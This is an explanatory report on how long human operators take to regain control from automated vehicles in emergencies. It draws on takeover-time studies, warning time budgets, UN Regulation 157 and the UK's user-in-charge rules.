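# Training for the delay in switching from automated to manual driving in an emergency

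## Who takes control, and what the delay consists of

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for part or all of a journey. Many still rely on a person to take control in a situation the automation cannot handle, and that switch takes time. At 108 km/h, a normal motorway speed, the vehicle travels 30 metres during each second of delay.

Suppose a car is driving itself at that speed, a lorry has broken down in its lane 150 metres ahead, and the automation does not brake. The car will reach the lorry in five seconds. If the brakes take effect after three seconds, the car has covered 90 metres and has 60 left. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², needs 56 metres from this speed, so the car stops just short of the lorry. If the delay is half a second longer, the car hits the lorry at nearly 50 km/h.

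The total delay is the time from the first sign of danger until the vehicle begins to respond effectively to the person. It depends a good deal on what the person was doing beforehand, which depends on the role the vehicle's design gives them.

### The people who may have to act

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for how person and machine divide the work of driving, defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task under limited conditions, such as on certain motorways in good weather, but the person must respond to requests to intervene. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures and limits, for instance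 by pulling over and stopping, so it needs no human fallback within its conditions. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to particular conditions. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same person can be using a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam and a Level 2 feature ten minutes later.

From here on, "operator" means anyone whose job is to take control from the automation. There are four main kinds.

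| Operator | What they may do beforehand | Can they expect a warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety driver (a trained person in a test vehicle) | Watch the road and the system all the time | No, though one may come |
| Level 2 driver | Supervise all the time, in some cars with hands off the wheel | No, though one may come |
| Level 3 driver | Look away and do something else, but not sleep or leave the seat | Yes, except for evident faults such as a burst tyre |
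| Remote operator (outside the vehicle, on a communication link) | Supervise constantly or stand by for a request, depending on the service | Depends on the service |

The safety driver's job is no easier when the automation under test is more advanced. The UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials on public roads lets organisations test any level of technology, provided that the safety driver monitors both the traffic and the vehicle's systems and can take over even without a request to do so. During trials, the safety driver in a prototype meant for Level 4 therefore works much as a Level 2 driver does.

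Level 2 drivers can easily misunderstand their role, because the car seems to be doing everything. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes United Nations rules that permit hands-free motorway driving at this level so long as the car constantly monitors the driver, who stays responsible. The driver is not guaranteed a warning, however. ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2018) uses the term silent failure for a limit or fault that the system neither recognises nor communicates. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes one on a California highway, in a Mercedes with a hands-free Level 2 system that was not yet on sale. The car failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path, and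 the reviewer had to grab the wheel.

A Level 3 driver can do some other things while the system drives but must stay ready to take control. When Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in the United States, drivers could play games or watch videos on the central display but could not nap or move their seats, and a camera checked that they were ready to respond, according to Thubron in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. The vehicle tells the driver to take control with a signal called a takeover request. SAE International describes a Level 3 system as able to go on driving for at least several seconds after the request, which gives the driver some time to respond.

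Few people have Level 3 systems today. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, reports that the revised Mercedes S-Class arrived in 2026 without Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, although the company is working on a successor. For the moment, a private driver who has to take over in an emergency is far more likely to be using a Level 2 system, which does not guarantee a warning.

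SAE International distinguishes two roles for people outside the vehicle, remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time. A remote assistant only supplies information or advice, such as confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag, while the automation does all the driving. Only the remote driver takes control, and the communication link adds to the other delays in doing so.

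### From the first sign of danger to the vehicle's response

Whoever the operator is, the same chain of events has to run:

1. Danger appears: an obstacle, a fault, or a wrong move by the automation.
2. The operator notices it, either directly or through a takeover request.
3. The operator understands it. This means regaining situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is about to happen.
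4. The operator decides whether to brake, steer or leave things alone.
5. The operator moves hands and feet to the controls and uses them.
6. The system releases control.
7. The vehicle responds, as brake force builds or the front wheels turn.
8. The danger passes.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the stages that *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists for a driver who receives a warning. Steps 2 and 4 are harder without a warning, because the operator has no signal to start worrying and must decide partly by guessing whether the automation is about to deal with the problem.

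Written as a sum:

**total delay = noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + release + vehicle response − overlap**

Step 8 is not part of the sum, but it has to fit into the time that remains. The change of control does not end the danger. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from 364 drivers on ordinary roads and examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before.

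The overlap term matters because drivers can move their hands to the wheel while still working out what is wrong. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a companion volume on designing takeover experiments, cites a study in which reading a news text or watching a video made no difference to how soon drivers grasped the wheel after a request. Those drivers then steered noticeably worse, apparently because they did not yet understand the situation.

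The driver's movement also overlaps with disengagement, the moment the automation stops controlling the vehicle. Among takeovers with braking or steering, Wang and Zhou found that the driver acted first in 65.6%, and that the median lead over disengagement was 0.08 seconds, about two and a half metres at 30 m/s. In the rest, the input began at disengagement or later. The order depends partly on each system's logic. A driver can also cancel with a button, which leaves no pedal or steering trace, and pressing the accelerator may override the automation without switching it off.

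Release can even come first. According to both ISO volumes, a Level 2 system may stop controlling the vehicle at the moment it issues a request. The release then adds no waiting time, but nobody controls the car while the driver notices, understands and moves. If the system stays active after a request, the switch to manual driving may follow the driver's input immediately or come later, for example so that the system can first establish safe conditions for manual driving. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay a disengagement that the user requests.

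The driver's movement and the vehicle's response to it cannot overlap, because the brakes cannot respond to the pedal until the driver presses it. The automation may already be slowing the car, as a Level 3 system often does while it waits for the driver. This does not shorten the delay, but it reduces the distance the car travels during it.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) divide the same period differently in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. Their time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment the vehicle would reach the hazard. They subtract the takeover time, which is the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, and call the remainder the takeover buffer. The part of this buffer that the driver needs to finish the evasive manoeuvre is the safety buffer, and the rest is the comfort buffer. With a budget of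 seven seconds, a driver who first brakes after 2.5 seconds and finishes the manoeuvre after six has a safety buffer of 3.5 seconds and a comfort buffer of one.

This scheme suits designers who have to choose when to issue a warning. It is less suited to training because it includes release and vehicle response in the safety buffer instead of listing them separately, so a slow system can't be distinguished from a slow driver. The scheme also starts at the takeover request, so it doesn't apply to a Level 2 driver who never gets one.

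### Why published takeover times disagree

Measured takeover times vary widely, partly because drivers and traffic differ between studies and partly because studies time the takeover differently.

The delay is commonly defined as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, traces this definition to an ISO document. Some researchers take manual driving to start at the first visible sign that the driver is physically back at the controls, such as hands on the wheel or a press of a button. Others take it to start at the first deliberate steering or braking input, which in practice usually means turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal down more than 10%. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle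 Avoidance Behavior* credits those two thresholds to experiments by Zeeb.

Actual studies scatter further than that:

- *ViE-Take*, a dataset on drivers' emotions during takeovers, stops the clock when the driver presses a button on the steering wheel.
- *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* had drivers press a button as they began the takeover and again when they had finished the manoeuvre, so the recorded duration can include the manoeuvre itself.
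- *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* counts the driver as back in control at 2 newton-metres of steering torque or 5% of brake-pedal travel, and its total takeover time then adds the period in which the driver steadies the vehicle.

In a hypothetical case, a driver's hands reach the wheel 1.2 seconds after the request, she turns it past 2 degrees at 2.4 seconds, and the car is running steadily again at 6 seconds. A paper could report any of the three as her takeover time. At 30 m/s, the car travels 36 metres between the first two, which is most of the distance the car in the opening example needed to stop.

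Liang and colleagues defined takeover time by the deliberate input in their review and excluded studies that used another definition. They argue that the time to get hands and feet in place hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, so it reveals little about whether the driver has understood what is happening. That seems right, and this report uses the same definition from here on unless a study measured something else. The deliberate input is still an early marker, because pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way down is far from an emergency stop.

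Studies also start timing the delay at different points. Many Level 2 takeovers have no request, so Wang and Zhou timed everything from disengagement. Their 0.08 seconds is the gap between two events at the end of the takeover sequence, not a reaction time. The starting point for the "time budget" varies too. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* counts it from the onset of the event, so its figure will be longer than one counted from the request whenever the request comes after the onset.

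### Planned handovers and emergencies

A mode transition is any transfer of control between the automation and a person, in either direction, and most are uneventful. ISO's 2018 report sorts the system limits that cause these transitions by how far ahead the system can detect them. A motorway exit is a long-term limit, which the system can announce well in advance. Roadworks that the system cannot handle are a mid-term limit, which leaves the driver a fixed time to respond and is typical of Level 3. Short-term limits, such as an object at the edge of sensor range, require an immediate takeover, and ISO treats them as typical of Level 2.

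ISO's 2020 volume separates transitions initiated by the system from those initiated by the driver, and divides driver-initiated transitions into optional and mandatory. A transition is optional when, for example, the driver switches the automation off to take a more scenic road, and mandatory when the driver sees that the car has failed to detect an obstacle. In the mandatory case, the driver has to notice the need to take over without an alert from the system.

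In a planned handover, the delay does no harm, even if it lasts fifteen seconds. The driver has time to put the phone away, look around, take the wheel and feel the car respond before anything depends on it. Somebody who has made hundreds of planned handovers may therefore never have had reason to notice the delay. In an emergency, each part of the delay adds to the distance the car travels before the driver has control.

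Smooth controls can add to the impression. Engadget's reviewer found the Mercedes easy to override, with no wrestling for the wheel. An easy override shortens only the time the car takes to release control, not the other parts of the delay. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a takeover as "not an instantaneous event" but a process both mental and physical. Some research simulators simplify the machine's part in this process. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal disengaged the automation and handed over full control at once, so the release time was zero by design. This is reasonable for studying drivers, but it does not show how long a particular production car or test vehicle takes to release control.

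An operator who thinks the switch is instant will judge the last safe moment by braking distance alone, which was 56 metres in the opening example. Such an operator might watch the gap to the lorry shrink, hoping the automation will react, and act when it reaches 56 metres. By then they have already noticed the danger, understood it and decided to act. But if moving the foot, releasing control and building up brake force together take one more second, the car travels another 30 metres at full speed, leaving 26 metres to brake in, and hits the lorry at about 79 km/h. The operator acted exactly as planned, but the plan left no time for these last steps. This is the practical reason why the UK Code calls training in the transition between modes "particularly important" and says safety drivers should know exactly how control passes.

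## How long people take to respond to a takeover request

In most experiments, drivers respond to a takeover request in two to three and a half seconds on average. When nothing is urgent, some take more than 20 seconds. At 30 m/s, the average driver travels 60 to 105 metres before braking or steering, and the slowest travel more than 600.

### What happens during those seconds

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviews 83 articles on takeovers and describes the response as three simultaneous processes. The driver looks back at the road and scans it, moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, and works out what is happening and what to do. The slowest process usually sets the takeover time. This is often the thinking, but a driver who is eating may decide what to do before they have put the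 food down.

Drivers with empty hands move them to the wheel almost by reflex, but a driver holding a phone first has to find somewhere to put it down. Drivers also look back at the road quickly, though later if the request is only an icon on a screen than if it is a sound or a vibration. In one experiment that McDonald and colleagues cite, drivers looked up more slowly after 20 minutes of automated driving than after five, but their takeover times did not rise significantly.

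The time drivers take to understand the scene and choose an action varies much more. A driver can see a stopped lorry by glancing ahead, but needs to check the mirrors to see a car coming up in the next lane.

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, simulated an emergency takeover. Drivers read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the takeover request came. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The first entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had about five seconds from the end of the text to see it in the mirror.

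Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 had a collision. Eight seconds is far longer than a typical takeover time, and most of those who crashed hit the first fast car, not the stationary vehicle. This suggests that they acted soon enough but did not know what was beside them. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the drivers to mark the other vehicles they had seen, and the speed of each, on a picture of the road. Drivers who had not crashed did better at this on average.

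The same drivers took nine tests of attention, memory and related abilities. Success was associated with good spatial memory, skill at following a moving target by hand and high annual mileage. Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses crashed more often, possibly because they had concentrated so hard on the text that they were slow to switch away from it. The best statistical model classified about 71% of the drivers correctly, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone would succeed. Taken individually, only two of the test measures differed significantly between successful and unsuccessful drivers, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This evidence is too weak to justify selecting operators by such tests.

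### The measured times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. According to Liang and colleagues, the 520 mean takeover times in this meta-analysis range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues defined takeover time more broadly than this report does. They measured from the request or, if there was none, from the event on the road, and they counted a button press as a response.

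Each of the 520 values is the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reused the data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found only one value above 8.7 seconds. They dropped that value, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. Individual drivers could have been much slower than their group's average, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, so these averages don't show that drivers rarely take longer than nine seconds.

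*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) gives individual times for takeovers without any emergency. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), gives the details. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator on a three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a recorded voice prompted them to take control or give it back, and they were to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive they had nothing else to do, and in another they read a magazine whenever the automation was on.

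| | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other task | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

Reading a magazine added about 1.5 seconds to the median response time and spread the responses out, although the slowest response came from a driver who was not reading. Drivers could choose when to take over, so these times do not show how fast they could have responded. The times also include reaching for a button on a tablet in the centre console to switch the automation off. On the other hand, the frequent requests must have kept the drivers more alert to the next one than somebody an hour into a motorway journey would be.

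### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most responses clustered at the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. This is because there is a limit to how fast a person can respond but no comparable limit to how slowly. The slow responses matter more for safety than the typical ones, because those drivers are the ones who reach the hazard before they have taken control.

Some drivers need much longer to take over than the average suggests. Liang and colleagues list a group of young drivers in dense traffic with a mean takeover time of 3.52 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape that Eriksson found in his own data, one driver in twenty would need more than 5.7 seconds. In the extra 2.2 seconds, a car moving at 30 m/s travels about 65 metres. An engineer or instructor who planned for 3.5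 seconds would leave these slower drivers no time to brake.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports a high correlation between the mean take-over time and the standard deviation, so a condition that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. If a distracting task raised both figures in the example by half, the mean would rise by 1.8 seconds and the one-in-twenty figure by 2.8 seconds.

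Eriksson argues that designers should allow for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as they do when fitting seats to bodies. He complains that most of the papers he reviewed gave an average, often without the standard deviation and range. Designing for the 95th percentile still leaves out the slowest one in twenty responses, which is a lot if the consequence is a crash at motorway speed. Some of the worst responses never enter the statistics. Schnebelen and colleagues, for instance, excluded five people for technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding at all.

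### Simulators and real roads

Most takeover times were measured in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Eriksson repeated his experiment on the M40 and M42 motorways in England with 12 drivers, who had no other task while a Tesla Model S drove on Autopilot. Their median time to take control was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the slowest response took 15.4 seconds.

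Eriksson attributes most of the difference to the driving environment and suggests that a greater sense of risk on a real road could explain part of it. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in their controls and experience. The Tesla drivers could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk beside it, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. The Tesla drivers had also taken extended driver training, which the insurance required, and had used driver-assistance systems before.

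He also reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, but he sorted both lists in ascending order before comparing them, and two lists sorted this way always correlate positively. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it does not show that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

Manufacturers have reported much shorter times. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers responded to failures of its prototypes in 0.84 seconds on average, over 272 events. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in the cars of four manufacturers, whose separate averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They take this as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. But the driver's role could explain as much of the gap, because Google's drivers were employed to watch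 for failures, while many simulator participants were reading or playing a game. This means 2.7 seconds is not a reliable estimate for a safety driver, and private drivers certainly can't count on responding in 0.84 seconds.

### What makes a response slower or faster

| Influence | Effect on takeover time | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time before the hazard | About 0.3 s longer for each extra second | McDonald and colleagues |
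| Phone, tablet or book in the hand | Up to 1.6 s longer | McDonald and colleagues |
| Medium or dense traffic instead of light | 0.6 to 1.0 s longer in one experiment | Liang and colleagues |
| Request through several senses instead of one | About 0.2 s shorter | McDonald and colleagues |
| Age over 60 | From no clear difference to 0.7 s longer | Liang and colleagues |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.1 s shorter | McDonald and colleagues |

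**Urgency.** When Ayoub and colleagues trained a program to predict the mean takeover times in the meta-analysis, urgency was the most useful of 18 variables. People respond faster when they can see that the situation is urgent, but only up to a point. Eriksson cites an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers took 8.7 seconds on average when the request came 30 seconds before the critical event. With two seconds' notice, they took 4.3 seconds on average, which was more than two seconds too late.

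**Other tasks.** Holding a device affects response time more than being busy does. Handheld devices lengthen the response fairly consistently. Results are mixed for tasks that leave the hands free, and many studies found no significant effect, though Zhang and colleagues found that visual tasks slow people down. A mounted phone is therefore better than a handheld one, but a driver watching a film on it still loses track of the traffic.

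McDonald and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Gold and colleagues in which takeover times were longest at a traffic density of about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Gold and colleagues suggest that on an emptier road drivers can see at once that they can change lanes, and on a fuller road they can see at once that they can't. In between, they have to look for a gap and judge it.

**Type of alert.** Drivers respond most slowly to a request that only appears on a display. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 1.97 seconds when a sound accompanied it. Adding vibration to both did not make them any faster. More information does not always help. McDonald and colleagues mention a display that was meant to explain the situation but blocked the driver's view of the road, and takeover times rose.

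Zhang and colleagues found no clear association between age and takeover time. Individual experiments have had conflicting results, and age may have more effect on how people drive after taking over. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave 35 drivers under 35 and 35 drivers over 65 four seconds to avoid a stationary truck. When they had been doing a listening task beforehand, the older drivers steered less steadily and behaved more cautiously than the younger ones.

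**Practice and driver condition.** The 1.1-second gain from the first takeover to the second makes nearly all these figures harder to use, because many experiments average over several takeovers in an hour, while a private driver may go months before the first emergency request. Alcohol lengthens takeover times, according to McDonald and colleagues, while the findings on fatigue in drivers who stay awake are inconclusive.

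### Waking from sleep

A Level 3 driver must stay awake, but a Level 4 system might allow sleep. Some drivers have napped illicitly while using Tesla's Autopilot. *Resync* (2021) summarises earlier simulator experiments by Wörle and colleagues in which sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds. People given 15 seconds' warning drove significantly worse than normal, while 60 seconds appeared to be enough.

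Sleep inertia is the grogginess people feel after waking. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied it in 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. In a simulator, participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep on a reclined seat while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The seat then rose, an alarm sounded, and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds by pressing a button on the steering wheel. In a comparison drive, they stayed awake and listened to a podcast.

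Takeover times were clearly longer after the lightest stage of sleep. They also tended to be longer after deeper sleep, but not significantly, and with 24 people this does not establish that light sleep slows drivers more than deep sleep does. Drivers made more errors at the wheel after deeper sleep. Their hearts beat faster than when they had stayed awake, but their brain activity still showed the slow waves typical of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act at once raised the heart rate. A driver in this state may press the button promptly without being fit to drive. The length of the nap is a poor guide to the risk. In their first paper on the experiment, *Strategic naps in automated driving* (2025), the depth of sleep predicted the impairment better.

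People take far longer to respond after a nap when they are under no time pressure. *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025) describes 33 simulator drives by nine people in this situation. They switched to manual driving a minute and a half after the alarm on average, and the slowest took about three and a half minutes.

### Why quick responses are often worse

Drivers respond sooner when the warning is shorter, but by much less than the time they lose. Using McDonald and colleagues' figure of roughly 0.27 seconds per second of time budget, cutting the budget from seven seconds to four makes the average driver respond about 0.8 seconds sooner. That leaves about 2.2 seconds less for the manoeuvre itself, or 66 metres at 30 m/s, so even a driver with perfect judgement would have to brake or steer harder.

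A short time budget probably also worsens judgement. A hurried driver takes about as long as usual to reach the wheel, so they save time mainly by looking and thinking less, and may swerve without checking the mirror. In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, shorter time budgets led to harder braking, sharper steering, smaller gaps to the obstacle and more crashes. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from poor decisions and how much from having less room.

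Drivers with little time are also more likely to brake than to steer. This may be partly deliberate, because braking gives them time to look around and does not require a free lane, though it is dangerous if someone is following closely. In Schnebelen and colleagues' scenario, 41 of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision did so by stopping or slowing considerably, then changing lanes after the second fast car had passed.

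## How much warning a vehicle gives, and what it does if no one responds

A car can warn its driver only of hazards it has recognised. The longest possible time budget is therefore the distance at which it recognises a hazard, divided by the speed of approach. A car travelling at 30 m/s that recognises a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead can give at most 6.7 seconds' warning. To give ten seconds, it would have to recognise the lorry at 300 metres.

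Liang and colleagues note in their 2026 review that time budgets usually assume the car keeps its speed and lane after the request. But a car can gain time by slowing down. If it brakes gently (2 m/s²) from the moment of the request, it takes ten seconds to cover the 200 metres and arrives at 36 km/h instead of 108. This works only if the system can still control the car and the traffic behind has room to slow down.

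If a limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car's sensors don't restrict the warning, and designers can choose almost any time budget. They then need to know how much time is enough and whether a warning can come too early.

### How long a warning should be

Experiments with distracted drivers commonly use a time budget of seven seconds, but some researchers doubt that this is enough. Among the 100 articles that Liang and colleagues reviewed, one reports that drivers had low situation awareness with this budget, and another that it may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. A third found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

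Researchers' recommendations for how much warning to give range from 5 to 15 seconds. Their studies tested different people in different situations and had different aims. One team, which wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, considered ten seconds acceptable. In another study, older people said they preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the driver cannot act before reaching the hazard. A longer budget improves outcomes by giving the driver time to look around and complete the manoeuvre. Eventually extra seconds stop helping, and outcomes slowly get worse. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

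The evidence that short time budgets do harm is much stronger than the evidence that overly long ones do. The evidence on overly long budgets mostly concerns drivers' satisfaction and attention. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers were happiest with an interval of seven seconds, and at nine seconds they gave more attention to their other task.

Liang and colleagues sketched the curve from this literature and say it still needs testing. Their "outcome" combines safety, driving quality and the driver's experience. In their account, safety stays high beyond the peak while efficiency and the driver's experience decline, so the position of the peak must depend on how much weight comfort gets. If only collisions counted, the curve might level off and never fall. They recommend simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long, scored on both the driving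 and the driver's opinion of it.

### Adapting the warning to the driver

No fixed budget suits both a driver who responds in two seconds and one who needs six. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should estimate how long this driver will take in this situation, and add a margin:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer**

One analysis subtracted the takeover times measured in studies from the time budgets those studies recommended, and called the remainder the buffer. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds, or about 260 metres of travel at 30 m/s. These averages combine very different experiments, so they are only a rough guide, but they do show that most of a recommended budget is for what happens after the driver's first input. The buffer also covers errors in the predicted takeover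 time. If a driver takes 5.7 seconds instead of the expected 2.65, about three seconds remain.

To predict how long the driver will need to take over, a car could use cameras and other sensors to check where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. Liang and colleagues consider these the best-tested signals and suggest adding information about traffic and the road where it is available. Heart rate and similar measurements are less reliable. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so the amount of warning the car chooses to give changes the takeover time it has just predicted.

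In a 2025 simulator study, Liang and colleagues tried to find the best buffer. Fifty-seven drivers sat in a car that drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway, and watched a blue box change position on a screen. In the harder versions of this task, they had to press a button when the box returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. Seven seconds before it would have reached a crash scene, the car gave three beeps and a request to take over. The drivers then had to pull out, pass the crash and return to their lane. Each driver did this nine times, with three versions of the task and 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre.

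In denser traffic, drivers felt that the same seven seconds of warning was less adequate, and they braked and steered harder. A harder memory task made the takeover feel riskier and brought drivers closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Buffers of about five to six seconds were associated with the best combination of safety and comfort.

Every request in that study came seven seconds before the crash scene, so only drivers who responded within one to two seconds had a buffer of five to six. They may have done better because they were more skilled or had an easier situation, so that last result does not show that slower drivers would do equally well with a longer warning. After each takeover, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. The buffer they preferred was fairly stable across traffic levels and tasks, but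 they had not tried longer or shorter warnings. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, which offered buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, drivers liked four seconds best.

An adaptive system still cannot warn of a lorry before detecting it. If the system calculates that 8.65 seconds of warning are needed but the sensors allow only 6.7, the car has to slow down or deal with the lorry itself. Adaptive warnings would also be harder to learn, because the driver could not get used to one interval. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars present the time budget to drivers as an uncertain estimate.

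### The ten-second rule and its exceptions

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without input from the driver. According to the UN treaty record, it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

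The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The driver has at least ten seconds to respond, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). If the driver does nothing, the car stops by itself. Liang and colleagues report that Mercedes also gives its drivers ten seconds.

This ten-second period runs until the car stops waiting for the driver, whereas a time budget runs until the car reaches the hazard. For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the car must make its demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. Suppose it continues at 30 m/s for ten seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 300 metres while waiting and another 150 while braking, so it must make the demand at least 450 metres before the event, which is a time budget of 15 seconds at 30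 m/s.

The rule does not guarantee ten seconds' notice of a sudden danger, such as a load falling off a lorry 80 metres ahead, because no system can give that much warning. The United Nations regulation makes the system responsible for every situation that arises while it is active, including failures. When a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle reaches this point 90 metres away, three seconds before it would hit it.

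A severe failure is another exception. If the car loses electrical power, brake function or tyre pressure, for example, the system may begin stopping the car without waiting for the driver. The driver may look up from a film to find the car already braking. They can override the system at any time, even before they know why the car is braking.

### Whether ten seconds are enough

The Department for Transport report reviews earlier research and describes a simulator experiment on 97 people at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each person made eight short drives. While the car drove itself, they watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris on a handheld one, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. After two to four minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

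Participants had up to 30 seconds and were to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Some needed more than ten seconds, in some cases because they carefully put things away first. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver. The experiment shows that drivers do not automatically respond within ten seconds, but not that informed drivers would miss the limit, because nobody had told the participants about the ten-second rule.

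Drivers who took over quickly were not always ready. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request, and many took control without stopping what they had been doing. More than 90% put the magazine away completely, but only 12% did so with the handheld phone at UCL, compared with 83% at Loughborough. At UCL, any input to the steering wheel or pedals gave the driver control, whereas at Loughborough the driver had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control. Having to declare themselves ready may have prompted people to put the phone down first, although the Loughborough group was small and the simulators differed in other ways.

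UN Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off films and games on its own screens when it issues a transition demand. This doesn't help with the driver's own phone. Many participants in the experiment could not turn the Tetris game off properly, and it went on playing music from the passenger seat while they drove. Some kept glancing at it or tried again to switch it off.

Research cited earlier in this report suggests that ten seconds may also be too short to understand the traffic. Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the positions of the other vehicles. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the vehicles' relative speeds. Drivers need this information mainly to change lanes, not to brake.

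### The rules in December 2026

The UK bases its rules on a 2022 proposal by two law commissions. The proposal introduced the role of user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could drive but is not legally the driver while a self-driving feature is on. According to the Department for Transport, the user-in-charge need not watch the road but must be qualified and fit to drive, and must take control after a transition demand. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made this role part of the law. The Act requires the vehicle to give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control, and to be able to cope safely if they do not take control, but it does not set the time in seconds. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

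A broader UN regulation is nearly complete. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They cover systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules were approved both as a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and as a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

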